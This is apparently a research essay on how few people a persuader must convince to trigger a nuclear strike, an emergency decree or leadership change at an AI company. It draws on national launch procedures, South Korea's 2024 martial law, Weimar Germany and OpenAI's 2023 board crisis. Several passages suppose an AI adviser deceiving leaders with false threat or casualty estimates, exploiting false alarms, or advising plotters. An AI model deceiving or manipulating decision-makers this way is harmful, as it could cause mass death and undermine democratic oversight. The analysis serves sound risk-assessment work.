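| France | The president alone, though two military chiefs may be involved |
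| United Kingdom | The prime minister alone; submarines also carry sealed instructions in case an attack destroys the government |
| Russia | The president, defence minister and chief of the general staff all have access to the codes, but it is unclear whether all three must agree |
| China | Probably the Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping; the procedure is secret |
| India | A political council chaired by the prime minister |
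| Pakistan | A council of civilian and military leaders chaired by the prime minister |
| North Korea | Kim Jong Un; a 2022 law also provides for automatic retaliation if an attack endangers the command system |
| Israel | Unknown, as Israel doesn't confirm that it has nuclear weapons |

In at least three of these countries, and probably in North Korea too, a persuader would need to convince only one person. The councils may offer less protection than their size suggests, because if members owe their positions to the chair, convincing the chair may be enough.

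### Persuading a president to strike first

Officers have the most time to question a launch order when no missiles are on their way. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that they would look for an "entering argument", meaning a reason to be discussing nuclear weapons at all. If they found none, he said, they should tell the president they need more information, bring in other senior officials, and refuse the order if it is illegal. He thinks it implausible that they would just comply. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs, also says a president can't start a nuclear war on a whim.

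Kurtz (2024), in *Worried about POTUS Nuclear Weapons Authorization?*, is even more confident. Kurtz, a retired air force officer who teaches nuclear studies, argues that the president is in effect asking the military to launch, and that officers would refuse an illegal attack even if it ended their careers. As evidence, Kurtz cites senior officials, such as defence secretary James Mattis, who resigned from the first Trump administration over policy. But resigning doesn't cancel an order, and may make room for someone who will carry it out.

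Others expect less resistance. In the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, the former launch officer Bruce Blair warned that the launch procedure is so fast and centralised that a president might "railroad" commanders into a first strike without apparent cause. The Congressional Research Service takes a middle position, expecting doubts about legality to lead to consultation and changes to the order more often than to a refusal.

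Most of this argument is about a president who has lost touch with reality. A president who has been talked into a strike is harder to stop, because the persuader will have supplied a justification for it. Such a president could sound calm, cite intelligence and answer the officers' questions.

This is easier during a war, when nuclear weapons may already be under discussion and a strike is easier to justify in law. Weaver isn't very worried about a president suddenly going mad in peacetime, but says there isn't much protection against a president "being erratic in a war". Under the laws of armed conflict, the harm to civilians must be proportionate to the military aim. Weaver gives the example of a strike that kills 7 million Russian civilians but saves 170 million Americans, which he considers proportionate. The president would have to show lawyers that the strike would save that many people.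 A persuader who could supply a convincing but false estimate would give the president a motive and make the order look lawful.

The prepared options also save time because lawyers have already reviewed them. Planners can design a small new strike fairly quickly in a crisis, but not one that uses hundreds of weapons. Klippenstein (2026), in *Trump’s Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*, published testimony by Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, that the department is giving the president more nuclear options. Colby said they are meant to deter or respond to a nuclear contingency. If they include more limited strikes, a president might be more willing to consider those.

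Presidents have strong reasons to resist, however. CSIS's *A Sobering Duty*, which examined each president's experience with the nuclear command system, found that most were horrified by what they were shown. In 2025, President Trump said of nuclear weapons at the UN General Assembly that "we just can't ever use them." An AI system that can change survey respondents' opinions about tax policy may be far from able to overcome this aversion.

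Officials can also influence a president by treating a decision as already made, as they did before the only use of nuclear weapons in war. The first memo Truman read about the atomic bomb, in April 1945, assumed that the United States would use the bomb once it was ready, and stated that "the target is and was always expected to be Japan." Truman had no part in choosing the target cities, and the written order to bomb them cited the approval of the secretary of war and the army chief of staff. Truman later insisted that the final decision had been his, but some historians think he inherited it.

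The person who drafts a president's briefing can have great influence by presenting a choice as already made. But many of Truman's officials wanted to use the atomic bomb themselves. They were not carrying out a lone persuader's scheme, and almost no one was left to win over.

### The Iran war

The United States began a campaign of strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, and the war made sole authority a current political issue. On 7 April, Trump threatened that "a whole civilization will die tonight" unless Iran met his demands. Vice President JD Vance then mentioned tools that the government "so far" had not decided to use. The White House denied that he meant nuclear weapons, Cronkite News (2026) reported. Trump withdrew the threat the same day. On 23 April he said that nobody should ever be allowed to use a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Dismisses Using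 Nuclear Arms Against Iran as Talks Stall*.

In late October, the campaign group Back from the Brink accused Trump of making several threats to use nuclear weapons after the midterm elections, in its *Sign-on letter on Trump’s threats to use nuclear weapons against Iran* (2026). Common Dreams reported that more than 200 organisations had asked Congress to prevent an attack, in *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* (2026). The conservative commentator Tucker Carlson also warned that Trump might consider a strike.

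Some of the debate was about Trump's character. Slovic and McDermott (2026) argued in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that Trump has many of the psychological traits that can lead a president to use nuclear weapons unwisely.

The legal argument applies to other presidents too. US policy is to consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances" to defend vital interests, and Kurtz treats any order outside those limits as illegal. But Executive Functions' *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons* points out that the policy is a statement of intent that doesn't bind the president, and that Trump used similar language about national interests to justify the strikes on Iran. It adds that government lawyers had recently accepted the president's claim that the country was at war with drug cartels, apparently without questioning it. If lawyers accept the president's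 account of events, a persuader who has changed that account doesn't need to deceive the lawyers too.

Congress had little effect on the war. In June, the House voted 215–208 and the Senate 50–48 to order US troops out. *Hold Fast* (The Steady State and Curlee, 2026) explains that the fighting continued because the resolution lacked the force of law. A majority of both chambers was therefore not a decisive group for ending the war.

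In April, former CIA analyst Larry Johnson repeated a report that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had stopped Trump from using the nuclear codes, but admitted a day later that he had no confirmation of it (Lead Stories, 2026). The report spread widely and, if true, would have been the first known case of its kind.

### Has anyone refused?

Nobody refused a valid order from a national leader to use nuclear weapons in the four earlier episodes usually cited by people who trust individuals to refuse such an order.

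In 1974, as Richard Nixon's presidency was collapsing, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly tried to limit Nixon's control of the armed forces. In one account, he told the chairman of the Joint Chiefs not to carry out the president's military orders without checking with Schlesinger first. In another, he told commanders to check any nuclear order with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. Historians still dispute what happened. Nixon never gave such an order, so we don't know whether the commanders would have checked.

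The evidence from 2021 is better because General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described his actions to Congress. After the attack on the Capitol on 6 January, he told officers in the nuclear command system to involve him if an order came. He had also phoned his Chinese counterpart to say that the United States was not planning an attack. In a memo to Congress, Milley wrote that he was part of the "chain of communication" but not the "chain of command". His job would have been to help authenticate the order and make sure the president understood the consequences. Knight-Boyle notes that the officers had no duty to follow Milley's or Schlesinger's instructions. Milley's case shows that a general can arrange to be consulted, which might be enough to prevent a launch if the president is open to argument.

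The other two cases are Soviet. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US ships dropped small explosive charges to make the submarine B-59 surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, recalled decades later that the exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. Savitsky then talked to two other officers, including Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, and decided to surface.

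Orlov's account describes a conversation that calmed the captain, Savitsky, while popular versions have Arkhipov saving the world by casting the only vote against firing. Other veterans have questioned how close Savitsky came to using the torpedo. Moscow had sent no order to fire, so the episode doesn't show an officer refusing one. It is better evidence that one calm colleague can correct a false belief under extreme pressure.

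In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre when satellites indicated that the US had launched one missile and then four more. He reported the alert as a false alarm, although he couldn't be sure. He later explained that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alert.

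Petrov didn't control any weapons, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation even if he had reported an attack. His case supports only the narrower claim that a person who passes on information can keep a false warning from reaching a leader as fact. An AI system that summarised the same data for everyone could remove that protection unless someone still checked the original signals.

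### Convincing a leader that an attack is under way

US satellites detect the heat of a missile launch almost at once and send the data to several command centres. Teams at Strategic Command and at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning organisation, judge whether the threat is real. Ground radars, which work on a different physical principle, can confirm a long-range missile about ten minutes after launch. Increasingly senior officials join a conference call before the president does, but if the attack looks massive, the president joins almost immediately.

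A missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take half as long. Some of that time is needed to detect the attack and transmit an order, so analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. The president could give the order before radar had confirmed an attack.

An AI adviser that simply told the president that missiles were coming would probably fail to start a war. The president would contact the command centre, where officers would see nothing on their screens. The lie would work only if the warning teams, the officer running the conference, the head of Strategic Command and any senior advisers on the call all believed it too. The AI would have only minutes to persuade at least half a dozen people.

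The people involved in a launch decision could all be wrong together if they relied on the same faulty data. To exploit this, a persuader would have to either hack the satellite and radar feeds, which isn't persuasion, or wait for a false alarm to occur on its own. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States received several false warnings of nuclear attack during the Cold War. Weaver says warning teams can be very confident that a signal is real but are almost never certain.

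In 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency pressed the wrong button and sent residents an alert that a missile was on its way. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction by text message, longer than a missile from Russia would take to arrive. The military knew there was no missile, so the false alarm did not come close to causing a nuclear launch, but in a crisis some people might have suspected that an enemy had disabled the warning system.

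During a warning of nuclear attack, the persuader's best argument would be that the president must launch the land-based missiles now or lose them. William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Tom Collina argue that US policy already pushes presidents towards this choice. A good adviser would answer that submarines would survive the attack and could retaliate later. The US government confirmed in 2022 that it doesn't need to launch while under attack, and nothing obliges a president to. A president who already understood this would be much harder to rush.

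### Which is more likely?

Persuading a president to strike first would probably be easier, at least during a war or a crisis. The persuader would have weeks to make the case, and fewer people would have to make the same mistake. Dumbacher writes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that most analysts worry more about miscalculation or escalation during a conventional war or a crisis than about a massive surprise attack.

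The most dangerous false belief may be that an enemy is about to attack. Officers can check sensors for missiles in the air, but sensors can't detect what a foreign leader plans to do. The belief would also give the president a legal justification for striking first and a deadline that discourages further checking. The intelligence agencies would be the main protection, if they had independent evidence and the president asked them.

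The number of people who must share this error depends on how the officers see their job. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an AI adviser has a 5% chance of convincing a president in a crisis that an attack is coming. If the command-centre chief and the head of Strategic Command would each independently go along with the order half the time, the chance of a launch is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1.25%. If both accept any order from a president who sounds rational and says the country is in danger, the chance is 5%. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether a couple of officers are willing to doubt the president.

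Those officers only have to find the president's beliefs plausible enough that refusing the order looks like a crime. Disobeying a lawful order in wartime can carry the death penalty, and the officers would have to judge whether the order was lawful without a court's guidance.

### Proposals for reform

Some proposals would require at least one other official to agree to a launch. *Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, a law journal article, recommends requiring the consent of the president, vice president and defence secretary. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed a weaker check. Unless the country is under attack, the defence secretary would have to certify that the order is valid and the attorney general that it is legal. A bill that Representative Scott Peters introduced in May 2025 would require the defence secretary to certify to Congress that any first strike is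 valid and legal.

Requiring a second official's consent could weaken deterrence, because that official might be dead, unreachable or opposed when the country needs to retaliate, and an enemy might count on this. Someone who wanted to prevent retaliation could also target either official. An exception for enemy attacks would solve much of the problem, but officials would have to decide what counts as an attack, and a president who believed one was imminent would want to use the exception.

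Knight-Boyle also doubts that giving an unelected official a veto would be constitutional, or that someone the president appointed would be much of a check. The vice president is a better candidate in both respects, because vice presidents are elected and the president cannot fire them.

Another option is to require the president to consult people without giving them a veto. *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control* (2021) argues for a law that sets out a process of deliberation, and defends it as constitutional. *Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* objects that consultation wouldn't constrain the president enough. That is a serious problem if the president is determined to launch whatever anyone says, but it matters less if someone has misled the president, because hearing the other side may be enough to change the president's mind.

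Other reformers want to require Congress's approval for any first use of nuclear weapons. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced a bill to do this in January 2025. It would raise the number of people who must agree to a first strike from one to hundreds. In April 2026, after Trump's threat against Iran, the Union of Concerned Scientists (2026) called for a law banning first use altogether.

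Critics of these limits note that allies without nuclear weapons rely on the United States to deter devastating attacks of any kind. The threat of a US first strike would be less credible if an enemy thought Congress would refuse to approve one or take too long. The limits also raise legal difficulties, because Congress would be restricting the commander-in-chief's choices in a war that might already have begun, and because the line between striking first and responding to an imminent attack is unclear.

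Congress has passed none of these bills, and Dumbacher thinks the limits on first use are unlikely to advance. The 2025 bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Even a bill that only required the defence secretary to notify Congress before certain nuclear strikes was sent to committees and went no further, according to ProPublica's *H.R.8902* (2022).

The remaining proposals would give the president more time. Perry and Collina want to end the option of launching on warning and take land-based missiles off alert, so that nobody can fire them within minutes. Weaver objects that the missiles' guidance systems often fail to restart after being switched off. He also fears that in a crisis Russia and the United States would race to put their missiles back on alert, and that whoever finished first might be tempted to strike.

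Under a different plan, called "decide under attack", the president could choose to retaliate but order the military to wait until a set time. Dumbacher expects the military to resist this plan because it could weaken deterrence and worry allies. Feaver has suggested better missile defences, which would let a president wait while interceptors dealt with the attack. Russia and China could respond by building more missiles, and both already cite US defences as a reason for developing new weapons.

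More time to decide whether to launch would help against a false alarm, because radar operators and advisers could correct the mistake. It would do less to stop a deliberate first strike, since the president can already take as long as they want to decide on one. The United States still keeps its land-based missiles ready to launch within minutes.

Knight-Boyle concludes that nobody has yet found an alternative to sole authority without serious drawbacks, and that only eliminating nuclear weapons would remove the danger. A president could introduce new checks without Congress, but has little reason to limit their own power. A successor could also abolish those checks.

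### What governments have agreed about human control

In 2022, the United States, the United Kingdom and France promised to keep humans in control of the actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use them. Both are political commitments, not treaties, and neither includes a way to verify compliance.

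The agreement between Biden and Xi addresses the possibility of a machine launching a nuclear weapon by itself. Like any rule against autonomous control, it doesn't cover a leader whom an AI has persuaded to launch one. The 2022 promise also covers the information used to make the decision.

Dumbacher, who worked on the agreement with China, considers inaccurate information the main risk that AI poses to nuclear systems. Most current upgrades to US nuclear forces don't involve advanced automation, but the likely exceptions are planning, early warning and combining intelligence data. Deepfakes in the news could also mislead leaders in a crisis without affecting any military system. The 2022 promise doesn't specify how closely a human must check an AI's output, so an analyst who passed on an AI's intelligence summary without reading the original reports could still count as the human in control.

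## What can a leader do alone under emergency powers?

Emergency powers let a leader act without the agreement from others that decisions usually need before they take effect. They exist because a parliament may be too slow to respond to an invasion, for example. Anyone who objects has to get the decision reversed afterwards, which is possible for most decisions but not for a nuclear strike.

Someone who wants a new law has to persuade a majority, but someone who wants an emergency decree may need to persuade only one person. Opponents then have to find a majority to stop it, and the size of that majority varies a great deal.

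| Country | Who can start an emergency | Who can end it against the leader's wishes |
|---|---|---|
| United States, under the 1976 law as first passed | The president | 218 representatives and 51 senators |
| United States today | The president | 290 representatives and 67 senators |
| South Korea (martial law) | The president, after the cabinet has deliberated | 151 of the 300 members of the National Assembly |
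| Germany, 1919–33 | The president, with a minister's signature | A majority of the Reichstag (parliament), unless the president dissolved it first |

The US figures assume that every seat is full and everyone votes.

### One signature in the United States

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets the president declare a national emergency by signing a proclamation, and it doesn't define what an emergency is. Congress could originally end any emergency by a simple majority in each chamber, without the president's consent. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *Chadha* that Congress can't overrule the executive without sending its decision to the president to sign or veto, and Congress then amended the Act to comply. According to *There's bipartisan consensus on reforming the national emergency system*, testimony from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, this raised the vote needed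 to overcome an unwilling president from a simple majority to two-thirds of both chambers. That is an increase from 269 members of Congress to 357.

To keep an emergency going, a president needs only 34 senators or 146 representatives to vote against overriding the veto of a resolution to end it. The president's own party nearly always has that many, and most of them will back the president without persuasion. Someone who wants a lasting emergency therefore often needs to persuade only the president.

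In 2019, President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall after Congress had repeatedly refused him the money. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, calls this a break with a tradition of presidential self-restraint. Unlawful crossings were near a 40-year low, and Trump said "I didn't need to do this." The House voted 245–182 and the Senate 59–41 to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. It lasted until the next president ended it.

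The Act's routine checks are weak too. It requires each chamber to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending each emergency, but both chambers have treated these votes as optional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act*. An emergency also lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents routinely do. In *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted more than 40 emergencies in force, the oldest dating from 1979. Many of them exist to support economic sanctions.

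Reform bills introduced in Congress would end an emergency after 30 days unless both chambers voted to continue it. The president could still act first, but would then need a majority in each chamber, as with an ordinary law.

### What the signature unlocks

Declaring an emergency gives a president access to powers that Congress has scattered through many other laws. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, found 123 powers that a president may be able to use after declaring an emergency, and 13 more that require Congress to declare one. They include powers to restrict travel, control industrial production and close communications facilities. When the center released an earlier version of the list, Goitein, who co-directs its national security programme, said that some of the powers "seem like the stuff of authoritarian regimes".

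None of these emergency powers lets a president cancel an election, dissolve Congress or close the courts. A separate law, the Insurrection Act, allows a president to use troops at home without declaring a national emergency, but it doesn't let the army take over the work of government. A president who wanted to stay in power permanently would have to break the law or rely on a very strained reading of it, and many officials would have to cooperate.

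Courts have enforced these limits unevenly. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the wartime order that excluded Japanese Americans from the West Coast, a policy that put about 120,000 people in camps. In 1952, during the Korean War, it struck down President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills less than two months after he ordered it.

Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and used them to impose tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. These included the April 2025 tariffs, whose formula may have come from a chatbot. In its latest ruling on emergency economic powers, on 20 February 2026, the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the 1977 law doesn't authorise any tariffs, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*. By then the government had collected more than $130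 billion. It imposed replacement tariffs under a different law within hours, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, although that law requires Congress to approve any extension beyond 150 days.

The justices decided what the law allowed, not whether the emergencies were real. US judges seldom second-guess a president about whether an emergency exists. If a persuader has given the president a false belief about a threat, judges may still limit the president's response, but they are unlikely to correct the belief. The ruling also took about a year, which is slow in a crisis, though quick for a lawsuit.

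### South Korea, December 2024

At 10.27 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on live television. He accused the opposition, which held a majority in the National Assembly, of working with North Korean communists. The decree banned all activity by political parties and the Assembly, and put the media under military control.

Yoon had been talking about emergency action for about a year. At a dinner in March 2024, he reportedly told his defence minister, his intelligence chief and his head of security that he would declare martial law soon. Both the defence minister, Shin Won-sik, and the intelligence chief objected, and Shin called two other officials that night to discuss how to prevent it. In September Yoon moved Shin to another post and replaced him with the head of security, Kim Yong-hyun, who had gone to Yoon's high school and favoured the plan. Prosecutors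 say Yoon met Kim, the military counterintelligence chief and others about ten times to discuss it.

A sceptical adviser is a weak check on a leader who can replace them. Shin would have been a serious obstacle in March, since the defence minister passes on the president's orders to the army. By December the president had replaced him and no longer needed his agreement.

On 4 December 2026 an appeals court found that Yoon had also tried to create the emergency, by approving drone flights into North Korea in the hope of provoking an attack that would justify martial law (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026). Yoon's lawyers say the flights were a response to rubbish-filled balloons that North Korea had been sending south.

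#### The cabinet

South Korean law requires the cabinet to deliberate before a president declares martial law. Yoon called 11 members to his office shortly before the broadcast, but several of them, including Prime Minister Han Duck-soo, testified that he only told them what he had decided. Kim Tong-hyung (2026) reports in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* that Yoon told nine other members too late or not at all. The Constitutional Court found that no real deliberation had taken place, because he had neither let the ministers give their opinions nor obtained their signatures (English text in *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*).

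Prosecutors argued that Yoon first called only six ministers and added others at Han's suggestion to reach a quorum, according to The Korea Times' *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026). Yoon testified that he had planned a cabinet meeting all along, and the courts acquitted him of lying about it. If the prosecutors were right, Yoon convened the cabinet to make the decree look lawful.

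Some lawyers favour requiring a president to consult others before a nuclear launch, without giving them a veto. Yoon's case is evidence against this idea, because he had made up his mind months earlier and gave ministers a short briefing instead of the deliberation the law required. Consultation might still help a misled leader who is willing to listen.

#### The vote and the troops

The Assembly could end martial law with 151 votes. At 1.02 a.m., about two and a half hours after the declaration, all 190 members present voted to end it, including 18 from Yoon's own party. Yoon and his cabinet lifted martial law at 4.30 a.m.

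The margin was narrower than the unanimous vote suggests, because the rule requires a majority of all 300 members and an absence therefore has the same effect as a no vote. If soldiers and police had kept another 40 members out, the motion would have failed without anyone changing their mind.

Police and soldiers came close to stopping the Assembly from voting. Yoon called the national police chief six times, and the chief ordered a complete blockade of the building, so some members had to climb over the wall. Soldiers arrived by helicopter, and some broke windows to get into the main building. The Constitutional Court found that Yoon told the army's special warfare commander to break down the doors and "drag out all the people in there". The soldiers did not do it. In the Court's view, the Assembly was able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried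 out their duties passively.

Yoon had won over a handful of commanders, but he also needed hundreds of people on the ground to act fast against unarmed legislators. He had so little time that they could stop him by moving slowly, without openly refusing.

#### The courts

The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office in April 2025. Unlike the US Supreme Court in the tariff case, it examined whether there had been an emergency, and found none. Yoon had cited suspicions of election fraud and the opposition's attempts to impeach officials and cut the budget. The judges ruled that suspicions of fraud did not amount to a crisis and that ordinary politics could deal with the impeachments and budget cuts.

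In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. The Seoul High Court is due to rule on his appeal on 26 January 2027, and prosecutors want the death penalty, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026). His seven-year sentence for offences including bypassing the cabinet became final in July 2026. In the drone case, an appeals court reduced his sentence from 30 years to 23.

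Han's case shows how hard it can be to tell, at the time, whether an official who insists on proper procedure is trying to slow a leader down or to make the decision look respectable. On 19 November 2026 the Supreme Court overturned his 15-year sentence and ordered a retrial. According to Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial* (2026), the court ruled that suggesting a cabinet meeting and helping to summon ministers before the declaration did not make him part of the insurrection, but that pressing ministers to sign the decree afterwards did.

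### Germany, 1930–33

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution allowed the president to use the army and suspend basic rights when public order was in danger. The Reichstag could cancel any such measure by majority vote. Formally, this check was about as strong as South Korea's, but another article let the president dissolve the Reichstag, and up to 60 days could pass before voters elected a new one.

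In July 1930 the Reichstag cancelled an emergency decree that imposed the government's budget. President Paul von Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag and reissued the budget by decree. In the election that followed, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. In September 1932, deputies voted 512 to 42 against Chancellor Franz von Papen and his latest decree, but Papen said the vote didn't count because he had already put the order dissolving the Reichstag on the Speaker's desk. In all of 1932, the Reichstag passed five laws and Hindenburg signed about 60 emergency decrees.

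Adolf Hitler's appointment as chancellor is one of history's closest matches to the claim that persuading one person can be enough. Hindenburg had refused to appoint him in August 1932 and again in November. In January 1933 a small group, including Papen, Hindenburg's son Oskar and his chief of staff Otto Meissner, persuaded the 85-year-old president to change his mind. They told him that conservatives would outnumber Nazis in the cabinet and keep Hitler under control. Hindenburg appointed Hitler on 30 January.

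Four weeks after Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, an arsonist burned down the Reichstag building, and the cabinet presented the fire as the start of a communist uprising. The next day Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended freedom of speech, assembly and the press, and allowed the police to hold people without trial. The Reichstag could not cancel the decree because Hindenburg had dissolved it on 1 February. By the time a new Reichstag met in March, the police had arrested all 81 communist deputies or driven them into hiding. With stormtroopers lining the hall, the remaining deputies voted by 444 to 94 to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without them. Hindenburg's decree stayed in force until 1945.

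Hindenburg's change of mind was decisive only because Hitler already had everything else he needed except the president's signature. He led the largest party in the Reichstag, with a third of the vote, and had a private army of several hundred thousand men. Someone who won over a president but had no such movement would be in a position more like Yoon's, with a valid order and too few people eager to carry it out.

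### Why one check held and the other failed

A legislature's power to cancel emergency decrees is a weak check on a leader who can lawfully dissolve the legislature first. Hindenburg could do this to the Reichstag, but South Korea's president can't dissolve the National Assembly, so Yoon could stop it from voting only by force, in front of television cameras.

The legislatures also wanted different things. Yoon faced a hostile majority, and even his own party's leader opposed him. From July 1932, Nazis and communists together held more than half the seats in the Reichstag. Because they could bring down any government but would never form one together, many moderate Germans came to accept rule by decree as the only way to govern.

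How used people were to emergency rule also mattered. Germans had lived under a stream of emergency decrees for nearly three years by the time of the Reichstag fire, so one more was not obviously the end of the republic. South Koreans had not seen martial law for more than 40 years, and many knew what it meant. Won (2025), in *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*, lists the presidents who had used it to hold on to power between 1952 and 1980, and observes that a vote to lift it would have been impossible then. Martial law had a far worse outcome in May 1980 than under Yoon, because the army obeyed. The generals extended it to the whole country and closed the Assembly, and soldiers in the city of Gwangju killed well over a hundred people.

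South Korea's success also owed something to luck. Yoon acted on a weekday evening, when many members could get to the Assembly, and the cordon had gaps. A better-prepared plotter might have detained members before the broadcast or chosen a holiday, and an adviser who was good at planning could have suggested either step.

### What happens across countries

*Autocratization by Decree* (Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, 2021) compared years with and without a state of emergency in 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. It found that democracies were 75% more likely to decline during an emergency.

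That figure is relative. A democracy with a 4% chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year, for instance, would have a 7% chance in an emergency year. Most emergencies would still leave democracy intact, which fits the experience of the many countries that declared one over covid in 2020 and later let it lapse.

The figure also can't show that emergency powers caused the extra decline. Governments declare emergencies during wars, terrorist campaigns and economic collapses, any of which can damage a democracy even without emergency powers. The causation can also run the other way, when a leader who already means to dismantle democracy declares an emergency as one of the steps. Yoon, for example, wanted martial law first and then looked for a crisis to justify it.

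Researchers can partly avoid this problem by studying natural disasters, whose timing, like that of a leader's heart attack, does not depend on anyone's plans. *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, 2022) compares what happened after natural disasters in countries with different emergency constitutions, meaning the rules on who may declare an emergency and what they may then do.

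Bjørnskov and Voigt found that disasters of the same severity killed more people where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency, the opposite of what emergency powers are meant to achieve. Human rights also suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency. They had not expected this. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power.

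This is better evidence than a comparison of calm years with troubled ones, but it isn't conclusive. Even if earthquakes strike at random, a country's constitution depends on its history. A country with a history of strongmen may have both a constitution that grants generous emergency powers and a poor ambulance service. The result on rights is easier to believe than the one on deaths, because it is obvious how making emergencies easy to declare could harm rights.

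Bjørnskov and Voigt also report that nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. A persuader could therefore find a leader with such powers in almost any country, although the rules for ending an emergency vary widely, as between South Korea and Weimar Germany.

### Serious harm or catastrophe?

Most emergency decrees fall far short of causing mass death or the lasting loss of self-government. The US tariffs cost importers more than $130 billion, but the country kept its elections and courts, and a court struck the tariffs down. The wartime camps gravely and permanently harmed the people held in them, but American democracy survived.

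Prime Minister Indira Gandhi began India's emergency of 1975–77 by having the president sign the proclamation late at night, and she told her cabinet the next morning. Her government detained more than 100,000 people, censored the press and postponed elections. After nearly 19 months she called an election, apparently expecting to win, and lost it. Indians regained the ability to govern themselves only because she called that election.

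The most useful test is whether a decree leaves in place the people who could end it. The border emergency left them in place, although they were too few to succeed. Yoon tried to remove them with his decree, which might have become a catastrophe if it had lasted months instead of hours. The German decree of February 1933 and the law that followed it did remove them. The regime ended only when it was defeated in a world war, after it had murdered millions of people.

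Someone who persuades only a president can expect to cause serious harm that others can later reverse. For the harm to last, the president needs legislators to stay away or give in, and soldiers and officials to keep cooperating for months. In that time, opponents have many chances to act and the president may reconsider.

A leader looking for a pretext to declare emergency powers can cause mass death without much cooperation. The South Korean drone flights involved a few senior people and one military unit, and were meant to provoke North Korea, a nuclear-armed country, into retaliating. North Korea did not attack. If it had, the National Assembly could still have voted down martial law that same night, but the vote would not have ended the war.

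## How many people control a frontier AI developer?

A constitution usually specifies who can end a president's emergency powers. At a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, the equivalent rules are mostly in company documents, some of them secret. The clearest test came in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned to the job five days later.

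### Four votes at OpenAI

A non-profit board controlled OpenAI at the time. Investors had no vote, and any four of the board's six members could dismiss the chief executive. The members were Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the independent directors Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

Much of the evidence about what happened comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against the company. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, his sworn testimony from October 2025, Sutskever says he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but thought it wasn't feasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman. Then several directors left in quick succession. The board had nine members at the start of 2023, so dismissing Altman would have taken five votes, one more than the four later cast for it.

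Toner testified that the decision began when Sutskever confided his concerns to her (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The independent directors then asked Sutskever for evidence. He sent the three of them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other, using a disappearing message because he feared a leak. He kept the discussions from Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make them disappear".

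The four votes were less independent than they look. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who wasn't a director. The memo also repeated a claim Murati had heard from a colleague about why Altman had left an earlier job, and Sutskever didn't check it with that colleague. When a lawyer asked why he hadn't spoken to the people the memo named, he said it hadn't occurred to him. The memo suggested that the directors talk to some of them, but he didn't know whether anyone had. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

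The independent directors also had evidence of their own. Toner claimed that Altman had withheld information from the board for years (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Murati later testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth (Bloomberg, 2026, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Altman told the jury he was honest and trustworthy. OpenAI said in March 2024 that an outside law firm's investigation had found that his conduct did not require his removal.

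Whoever was right about Altman, the episode shows how a persuader could influence a board through an executive it trusts. If someone had convinced Murati of a false story, the independent directors would have read it in a memo from the chief scientist, and they might reasonably have assumed he had checked it.

### Five days later

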